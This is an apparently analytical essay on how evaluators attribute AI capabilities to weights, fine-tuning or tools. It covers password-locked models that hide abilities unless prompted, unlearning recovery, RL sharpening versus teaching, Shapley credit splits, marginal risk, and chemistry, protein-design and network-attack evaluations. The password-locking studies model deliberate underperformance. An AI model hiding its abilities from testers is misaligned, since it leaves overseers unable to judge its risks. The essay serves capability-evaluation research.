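The blank needs to be designed as carefully as the script. If a tool returns only error messages, the model may use its whole budget retrying it, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task alone. A run in which the prompt doesn't mention the tool is therefore worth adding. For a document, a good blank is an unrelated page of the same length.

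An evaluator learns more from changing a database's contents than from deleting them. If the system still gives the old answers, they came from the weights, as with the small models that had memorised fewer than 1,000 facts. For a tool that acts on the world, the evaluator can replace the tool with a simulation. For example, a fake payment service that returns realistic confirmations lets the evaluator check whether the model picks the right invoices and enters the right amounts, without sending any money.

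How a task is presented can also change whether a tool is enough. A one-line script can multiply two numbers that always appear in the same format. It fails if the numbers are somewhere in a 30-page contract and the user asks for the total cost of the order. Python still does the multiplication, but the system also needs a model that can read the contract and find the right two numbers.

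## Does fine-tuning surface an ability or teach a new one?

An evaluator can take away a tool or a document and test what the model does without it, but can't do the same with what fine-tuning adds, because that is stored in the same weights as everything the model learned before. When a model passes a test after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the whole subject or only brought out an ability it already had.

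The answer depends largely on the kind of fine-tuning. Imitation trains a model to reproduce example answers, which may contain material that is new to the model. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so it is less obvious how it could teach anything new.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

In most elicitation experiments, nobody knows beforehand what the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by using models whose abilities they had hidden. These *password-locked models* do well on a task when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise.

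To hide programming ability, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the locked model on correct solutions from GPT-4. They ran similar experiments with maths problems, criticism of faulty code and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

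On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is just a letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. Needing that many examples therefore doesn't prove that the training taught the subject.

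Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on demonstrations from one easily recognisable group of problems restored its performance on other groups. Fine-tuning on one ability could bring back others that they had locked with different passwords.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked model more accurate than Llama but less accurate than it was with the password, and extra demonstrations didn't close the gap. When nobody could write good demonstrations but software could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, as long as the starting demonstrations were not too poor. Evaluators would face this situation when a model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

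A lock added by brief fine-tuning might be easier to remove than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested a tougher lock based on circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's internal processing. The study compared fine-tuning with prompting and with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal values while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it, so a test that relied on prompts would have missed it.

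### Training on some facts and testing others

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make the model forget it. If a little retraining brings the knowledge back, it may have been in the weights all along, or the retraining may have taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested which had happened by fine-tuning the model on some of the "removed" facts and then asking it about others.

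Suppose the facts are the years of historical events. Learning when two countries signed a treaty doesn't help anyone work out when a volcano erupted. If the model can date the eruption after retraining on the treaty's date, the retraining can't have supplied the answer. If unlearning had erased both dates, the model would relearn the treaty's date but still be unable to date the eruption.

Deeb and Roger measure the result as a recovery rate:

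recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining

Also retraining the original model controls for side effects, such as practice with the question format. For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was above 88% with every unlearning method tested. More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent the recovery, even when it badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

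A model with no knowledge left can still guess, so its recovery rate wouldn't be zero. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 53%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the knowledge was still there, though slightly less than 88% of it.

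The test works because the facts are independent of one another. It works less well for skills, because someone who has learned a skill can solve problems they haven't practised. If training on 1,000 programming problems improves a model's results on different problems, the training may well have taught it something. For skills, the better clue is how much information the training had to supply.

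### When a stronger model supplies the content

Imitation can teach a model new abilities. In *distillation*, developers train a model on text written by a stronger one, often a large collection of long worked solutions. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the original model's at every *k* they tried. They conclude that DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave the smaller model ways of reasoning that it didn't have before.

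Some of that improvement could still be elicitation. One GPT-4 solution was enough to unlock a password-locked model, so the first few solutions from DeepSeek-R1 may mostly have gotten the smaller model to write longer answers and check them. A useful control would be to train the model on its own correct solutions instead of the stronger model's, which is close to what reinforcement learning does.

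### How reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts

In the kind of reinforcement learning at issue here, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used method, gives each attempt a weight called its *advantage*:

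*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / σ

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

If all 8 fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore gets no direct reward signal from the problems it most needs to learn. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

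1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

The chance that at least one of 8 attempts succeeds is above 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, and 0.08% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in games such as Go. When a Go program plays against itself, every game has a winner, so even a weak program gets a useful signal. But a language model trained on a maths problem that is too hard for it may never produce a correct answer, which can leave it without that signal.

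### The case that it only sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt per problem, but the base models (those without this training) caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

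They checked whether the base models were just guessing. Of the 25 school-level maths problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. For the hardest competition problems, the same was true of 5 out of 6, excluding one ambiguous case.

Yue and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each token of a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on its own most typical ones. They take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two problems with 16 solutions each. Perplexity is also an average over all the tokens in a text. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token that the base model would choose only once in 10,000 tries raises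 the perplexity by less than 1%.

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical version of the argument, which they call support preservation. If *q* is the base model's distribution over answers and π is the trained model's, then

supp(π) ⊆ supp(*q*)

where supp is the support, here counting only correct answers. The reasoning is simple. The model learns only from answers it produces, so it never gets to reinforce a correct answer that has zero probability.

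The theorem assumes that some answers have a probability of exactly zero and that the model trains strictly on its own current attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold. An ordinary language model already gives every correct answer some probability, so the theorem doesn't rule out its learning any of them. The argument also in effect assumes that only attempts at an answer can change its probability. In a real network, all answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding the model for looking for a second solution on easy problems may make it do so on hard problems it has never solved.

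They also prove a version for answers that are merely very unlikely. After a training step, the probability of such an answer is at most

γ + (1 − γ) e^β (τ + √(2δ))

where γ is the weight given to deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward, τ is the cutoff for "very unlikely", and δ limits how far the model has moved from the base model, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. The square root makes this a loose limit. Even without exploration, δ would have to be below 0.00005 to guarantee that the answer's probability stays under 1%.

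In another of their calculations, reweighting looks much more powerful. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1,000 and keeps the relative probabilities of different correct answers the same. A problem that the model solved once in 10,000 attempts becomes one it solves about once in 11. The model could already produce every answer it gives after training, but anyone using it would say it had learned to solve the problem. This ideal reweighting also never lowers pass@k, so when trained models fail at large *k* on problems they could solve before, the cause must be some difference between the actual training and this ideal.

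Wu and colleagues counted the questions gained and lost across a range of models. In the table, "gained" means that only the trained model solved the question, and "lost" means that only the base model did. The OLMo models had 256 attempts per question, and the others had between 1,024 and 8,192.

| Trained model | Questions | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
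| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but both are small. AceReason lost a net 28 questions out of 3,404, less than 1%. Some of the lost questions may be ones the base model got right by luck, because its answers vary more.

Longer training made the imbalance worse in one of their experiments. They followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training and tested it on olympiad problems. After 30 steps it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

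### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular choices that make a trained model better. They used 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained with GRPO. Training raised accuracy per attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the trained model on a shared piece of text. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models preferred different next tokens, in which case they used the trained model's choice. The models disagreed on about 4% of tokens, and these substitutions alone raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

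One of the borrowed tokens was always the opening word. The trained model consistently starts with "Alright", while the base model starts in many different ways. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" and letting it generate the rest raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovers 35% of the gain from training. A single common word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must be elicitation.

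The later choices added another 5.2 percentage points, but they are harder to interpret. Simple substitutes didn't match them. Accuracy reached only 14.7% when the base model's top-ranked token replaced the trained model's at each disagreement, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model's 4% share was roughly 250 tokens per answer. It based each choice on all the preceding text, and each choice changed what the base model wrote next. The 90.5% result shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution if something else steers it, but it could not do that steering itself.

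The study also tested whether reinforcement learning literally sharpens a model, making its most likely answers even more likely. Power sampling does this without any training. In the study's version, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On an easier set of maths problems, this raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On the examination problems, it brought no consistent gain. Power sampling uses only the base model's own probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning also uses grades that mark which answers were right.

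The habit of starting with "Alright" also shows how little Wu and colleagues' limit for unlikely answers rules out. "Alright" was not the base model's most likely opening, so its probability there was at most one half. Always using it is enough to make δ about 0.69, which puts the limit above 100%.

Zhang and colleagues' mixture kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Training had improved the model's choices but reduced its variety, and the mixture kept most of the improvement while losing less variety.

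### The case that it teaches

A maths problem comes with everything needed to solve it, but an agent that searches for information has to act on what it finds. To name the nationality of a film's director, it must first search for the director's name and then use that name in a second search. More attempts don't help if each allows only one search.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(*k*,*T*), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use up to *T* rounds of searching. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating expert searches. They tested each version on three sets of 100 questions, with 64 attempts per question. The table shows how many questions each version solved at least once.

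| | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no searching | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the sequential questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved five that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. It did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt per question, but it moved ahead with more attempts, and its lead grew as the number of attempts increased. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on maths.

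Five gains against one loss is weak evidence. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the maths questions, which the training didn't cover, there were three gains and three losses. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

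The contrast with imitation is stronger. On the sequential questions, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the version trained by imitation did not, and the reverse was true of one. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The base model used about 40 different sequences of searches in its 64 attempts at a question. Imitation cut this to about 15, and reinforcement learning raised it slightly to 45. Training on a small set of expert examples can apparently replace a model's varied strategies with a few that often fail.

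Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but they attribute this to a shift in probability towards strategies the base model already had. They define what a model can do as the set of questions it could solve with unlimited attempts. The base model gives every answer some probability, so by that definition it could already solve every question, and training could not have expanded what it could do. The two claims are consistent only if "could do" means within some practical number of attempts.

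The software company Databricks also trained a search agent, described in *KARL* (2026). It started from GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model than Zhai and colleagues used. One task was to write reports from biomedical papers, scored on how many of the expected facts they contained. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the better of two reports from the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the base model. If training had only made the base model's best reports more frequent, it should have been hard for two reports to beat the best of 16.

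*KARL* also reports results on questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the agent solved 37.2% of them at least once, even though Databricks had left these questions out of the training. This fits the idea that what a model learns on one problem can carry over to another it has never solved. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve these questions. If its success rate on each was just 3%, running it another 16 times would solve about 39% of them at least once. The trained agent should therefore be compared with a second run of the base model.

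Databricks did isolate one skill that training improved. During long searches, the agent periodically summarises what it has found, and training made these summaries more useful. When the base model did both the searching and the summarising, the system answered 44% of the questions in a hard search benchmark. Using the trained model only for the summaries raised this to 54%, while using it only for the searching raised it to 46%. Using it for both raised the score to 57%. The base model could already summarise, but it had not learned which details a later search would need.

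Cai and colleagues tried to work around groups in which every attempt fails. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the original model learned to imitate these solutions before reinforcement learning began. Across five models, pass@256 after three rounds averaged 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

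Because of the written solutions, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The solutions may not have taught the models much mathematics either, since one demonstration can bring out an ability a model already has. The models started with much lower scores than similar models got in other studies. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20% of the problems in a standard maths benchmark on its first attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured about 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters started at 15%, though Wu and colleagues measured 94% for an older and slightly smaller one. Scores that low suggest that the prompt, the length limit or the grading was lowering the results, so some of the problems that became "solvable" may have been within the models' reach all along.

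### Short and long training

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. They tracked the same features throughout training as the model learned to solve maths problems.

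Du and colleagues found that a short run of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features connected with layout, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around a formula. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They reproduced the effect without training by strengthening a few of these features in the base model, which raised the score to 19.2%. The short training had mostly taught the model to present its answers so that the grading software could find them.

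Du and colleagues then trained the model for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model was now getting more of the mathematics right. The gain is modest and rests on a small sample. All the published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, which would mean the model answered about 13 more correctly.

In a separate experiment with another small model, Du and colleagues took 29 school-level problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. When the base model answered with its usual randomness, it was right 23.5% of the time and solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so it could already solve these problems some of the time. They didn't run the same check on the questions the model began to get right during the extra 2,000 training steps, which would be a better test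 of whether long training adds something new.

The olympiad results of Wu and colleagues show that longer training can also narrow the range of problems a model solves. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the models, problems and training methods differ. But together they show that the number of training steps alone can't predict whether that range will grow or shrink. Wu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which prolonged training expanded what a model could solve on logic puzzles that were initially hard for it.

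### How much "never solved" proves

When a paper says a base model could never solve a problem, it means the model failed every attempt the researchers made. The table shows, with 95% confidence, how high the model's true success rate could still be after a given number of failed attempts.

| | Failed attempts | Success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| *KARL* | 16 | 17% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 4.6% |
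| Cai and colleagues | 256 | 1.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, most maths tests | 8,192 | 0.04% |

The studies that report new abilities made the fewest attempts per question, and Wu and colleagues, who made the most, found more losses than gains. The number of attempts may not explain this difference, because the tasks differ too. The two search studies had the agent make many decisions in a row, while thousands of attempts per question are practical mainly for maths. Running the base model thousands of times on the search questions would show whether the trained agents' gains remain when the base model gets that many attempts.

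Most of these experiments also used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training. They provide little evidence about what happens when a leading developer trains a much larger model for much longer on many kinds of task.

On long tasks, the difference between sharpening and teaching becomes small. Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, and the model can produce the right option each time but picks it only 90% of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, the model finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99%, the model succeeds in 37% of attempts, though it has only learned to choose better among options it already had. A tester who gave the base model 256 attempts would almost certainly see it fail every time.

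Whether to call the trained model's ability latent depends on what someone could have done with the base model, whose success rate was one in 38,000. If software can recognise a correct result and each attempt takes little time and money, a determined user may have been able to succeed without the training. If each attempt requires weeks of laboratory work or an email to a real person, that success rate is too low to be useful.

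## When a model and its tools succeed together, whose ability is it?

After fine-tuning, there is still only one set of weights to credit, but a model with a tool has two parts. If the system succeeds only when both are good enough, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. An evaluator can remove each part in turn and measure how far the score falls, but the two losses may add up to more than the total gain.

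### Two models and one tool

Suppose an evaluator gives the same tasks to a weak model and a strong one, each with and without a tool. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, using hypothetical numbers.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 | 10 |
| Strong model | 5 | 60 |

Swapping the weak model for the strong one adds 3 points without the tool and 50 points with it. The tool adds 8 points to the weak model's score and 55 to the strong model's. If the two improvements simply added up, the strong model with the tool would score 2 + 3 + 8 = 13%. The difference between that and the actual 60% is the interaction:

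60 − 10 − 5 + 2 = 47

A pattern like this could arise if the tool needs precise requests and the weak model gets most of them wrong. The highest score is 58 points above the lowest. The better model alone adds 3 of those points, and the tool alone adds 8. The other 47 appear only when the system has both.

The size of the interaction depends on how we expect the effects of two independent parts to combine. Replacing the weak model with the strong one multiplies the score by 2.5, and giving the weak model the tool multiplies it by 5. If these effects multiplied, the strong model with the tool would score 25%, leaving 35 points unexplained instead of the 47 left by adding them. Adding makes sense when each part solves different tasks, and multiplying makes sense when every task has two stages and each part improves one of them.

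### The Shapley split

Anwar and colleagues suggested using game theory to work out how much a model contributes to what it achieves with tools. The best-known rule for this comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a coalition should divide what they earn together. His rule adds the members one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average increase it brings.

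With two parts there are two orders. If the better model comes first, it gets 3 points and the tool gets 55. If the tool comes first, it gets 8 points and the better model gets 50. The averages are

model: (3 + 50) / 2 = 26.5  tool: (8 + 55) / 2 = 31.5

and together they make up the full 58 points. Each part gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

Shapley's rule is attractive because the shares always add up to the total gain, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and two interchangeable parts get equal shares. But splitting the interaction in half is a convention for sharing a payment fairly, and it doesn't show that the tool contains 31.5 points' worth of ability. Someone deciding whether to disconnect the tool needs a different number, the 55 points the strong model would lose without it.

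The split also depends on how the evaluator counts the parts. Suppose the tool works only with a password, and the evaluator counts the password as a third part. The tool and the password then get about 19.7 points each, and the model's share drops from 26.5 to 18.7, although the system has not changed.

The strong model's Shapley share depends just as much on which weak model it is compared with. If the weak model had scored 4% without the tool and 50% with it, the strong model's share would be only 5.5 points.

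### Necessary, sufficient and marginal

A part is *necessary* if the system fails without it, even with any available substitute. It is *sufficient* if it can do the task without the other part. If success means solving at least half of the tasks, the strong model and the tool in the example are both necessary and neither is sufficient. Evaluators can check this with the replacement test, by swapping each part for something simpler. A combination may be sufficient for harm even when no single part is. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that models that are each safe separately can be harmful together.

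A model's *marginal contribution* is what it adds for a person who already has the tool. Suppose that with the tool, a trained chemist solves 58% of the tasks and an untrained person solves 4%. If either can hand the whole job to the strong model, which solves 60%, the model adds 2 percentage points for the chemist and 56 for the untrained person. Neither number can be worked out from the two-by-two table, because it doesn't measure how people perform.

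### The case for measuring marginal risk

For harmful uses, this comparison measures a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches and looking for substantial increases in risk.

The best argument for this view is that a decision about a model should depend on what the decision would change. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine, withholding the model deprives legitimate users without hindering the attacker. A test without a baseline would count help as dangerous even if the attacker could get it from a good library. Drug trials similarly use a control group because some patients recover without the drug.

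*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the idea to attack scenarios ranging from phishing to espionage. It estimates the risk in each scenario twice, first assuming that AI brings no significant benefit and then assuming that every attacker makes full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws its baselines from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. When an AI system causes harm by acting on its own, there is no earlier attacker to compare it with.

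The main objection is that a model can remove the need for expertise, whereas comparing it with "the same tool without the model" assumes that the person can already use the tool. A specialised program may have been free to download for years and still be useless to anyone who can't prepare its inputs or understand its errors. Suppose 1,000 people have the training to use a tool, a million don't, and one person in 10,000 in either group wants to do harm. The expected number of would-be attackers is 0.1 in the trained group and 100 in the untrained group, so a model that adds nothing for experts but lets everyone else use the tool would raise the expected number of capable attackers about a thousandfold.

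Supporters of the marginal view can accept this and measure the model's benefit to novices as well as experts. They can also point out that some tasks require hands-on skills that a model can't supply through a screen. The disagreement is then about evidence, some of which has changed recently. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model released to a limited group in June 2026. The model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows, both of which used to require a specialist. These results don't measure how much an untrained person would achieve with the model's help.

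A moving baseline is another problem. If evaluators compare each new model with the best one already available, and treat any gain under 5 points as insubstantial, ten releases could each add 3 points, or 30 in total, without any of them counting as substantial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this slippery slope and advises against including every available model in the baseline, because some already lack adequate safeguards. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in a particular year, would avoid the problem.

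### Two chemistry agents from 2023

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built a system called Coscientist by connecting GPT-4 to a web search module, technical documentation, a code interpreter and laboratory equipment. In one test, they asked several systems how to make seven compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 a pass. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin, and was the only system to pass on ibuprofen.

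GPT-3.5 with web search did worse, mainly because it didn't follow instructions for formatting its output. The value of the search module therefore depended on the model using it, as in the imaginary example. For ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, GPT-4 with search scored below some of the other models. Boiko and colleagues suggest that this may be because the compounds are so common. If so, the other models' weights may already have contained good answers.

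In another task, GPT-4 needed documentation for an unfamiliar programming language, which controls Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely. With the documentation, the system wrote code that ran successfully and analysed a caffeine sample, although the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample.

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave 18 tools to GPT-4 and called the result ChemCrow. ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts and carried it out on a robotic platform at IBM. Overall, expert chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 did better only on easier tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on memorised training data.

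When a language model graded the same answers, it rated GPT-4 alone higher on average, because those answers were more fluent and looked more complete. The tools' measured contribution was positive with one set of graders and negative with the other. Grading errors would distort any split of credit between the model and its tools, so the grades need to be correct before the credit is divided.

A trained chemist could make aspirin or paracetamol without either system. Bran and colleagues expected ChemCrow to help experts and lower the barriers for non-experts, since chemistry programs are hard to learn and combine. They also warned that a tool becomes useless if the reasoning behind its use is flawed.

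### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to five target proteins. The word "intrinsic" credits the general-purpose models, but specialised models also contributed to the laboratory results.

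A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes how GPT-6.2 and specialised models divided the work of designing small binding proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. The specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, which determine what a laboratory makes, and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, had reported 19%.

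Those two rates don't show how much GPT-6.2 contributed unless the targets, sequence models, screening and laboratory tests were the same. Screening alone can change a success rate a great deal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 designs would bind, a rate of 1%. If screening keeps half of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, the laboratory will test 50 designs that bind and 495 that don't, a success rate of about 9%.

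A proper two-by-two comparison would run GPT-6.2's shapes and RFdiffusion's shapes through the same sequence models, with and without the same screen. It would show whether good shapes and good screening each help on their own or only together.

In OpenAI's other laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 designs (70%) still bound to the target. It also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 designs (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher, but the starting molecules already bound to their targets, which accounts for some of the success. Results for loops with random changes would help show how much.

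Computational tests give better evidence about the weights, although they can't replace laboratory tests. On MotifBench, which asks for proteins built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 was about 93% accurate at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. The general model therefore seems to already have some of the knowledge that protein engineers once had to get from a specialised model.

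For shape design, though, an engineer who already uses RFdiffusion has little reason, based on these numbers, to switch to GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 might help someone more if they can describe a protein in words but have never run design software.

### Changing the model and the layer separately

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) came closer to a full two-by-two comparison. They tested whether AI systems could carry out authorised attack exercises on simulated company networks. Their software layer lets the model choose broad tasks, which expert-written programs then execute. They counted a system as successful on a network if it reached at least one target in any of five tries.

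| | Networks where the system succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the layer | 37 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with an expert prompt and a plain command line | 3 of 40 |
| Ten different models, each with the layer | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Smaller models with the layer | 9 of 10 |
| Larger models without the layer | 2 of 10 |
| Models restricted to low-level tasks | 0 of 10 |

The layer mattered much more than the choice among these models. The table lacks results for smaller models without the layer. Since the larger models managed only 2 of 10 networks without it, the smaller ones would probably have managed between 0 and 2, which would mean the layer added 7 to 9.

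The expert-written programs were also hard to replace. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over all of their work, the system failed on all three networks Singer and colleagues tested. When the model took over only one kind of task, the system could succeed on all three, depending on which kind it was. Much of what the model lacked was therefore the ability to execute tasks reliably, which the experts had already built into the layer.

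These results don't show that the layer would succeed without a language model, because something still has to choose the tasks. A conventional automated tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions made little progress on these networks, but it didn't use the new layer. A fairer test would replace the model with a short script that chooses among the layer's five broad tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, and the exercises relied on known flaws.

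A layer that one model needs may be unnecessary for a later one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an entire simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all 10. The networks and software differ from those of Singer and colleagues, so the scores aren't comparable, but some of the skill that experts had to build into a layer in 2025 may now be in the model's weights.

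### Can small models match Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company restricted access and offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that would use the model to secure important software. Within days, researchers were arguing over how much of the achievement was due to the model.

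Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells AI flaw-finding, argued that most of the value lies in the system around the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to smaller, cheaper models. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, one small open model reproduced the full explanation, while another labelled the code safe.

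Fort presents these as tests of analysis after a good scaffold has narrowed the search, and says they don't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws from start to finish. Narrowing the search gives the model information it would otherwise have to find itself, about 13 bits if the scaffold picks the right function out of 10,000.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but correctly labeled the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the original. Repaired code closely resembles the faulty version, so false alarms are probably rarer on other code, but even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms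 in 10,000 sound functions. Fort replies that the rest of the system must filter them out.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, tested the search itself in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models looked for the same two flaws, with eight attempts per model at each flaw. When given the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding and explained part of the flaw in only 3 of 80 attempts. They did much better when given only that function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, though Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts had given away too much, and that recognising a published flaw is far easier than discovering it.

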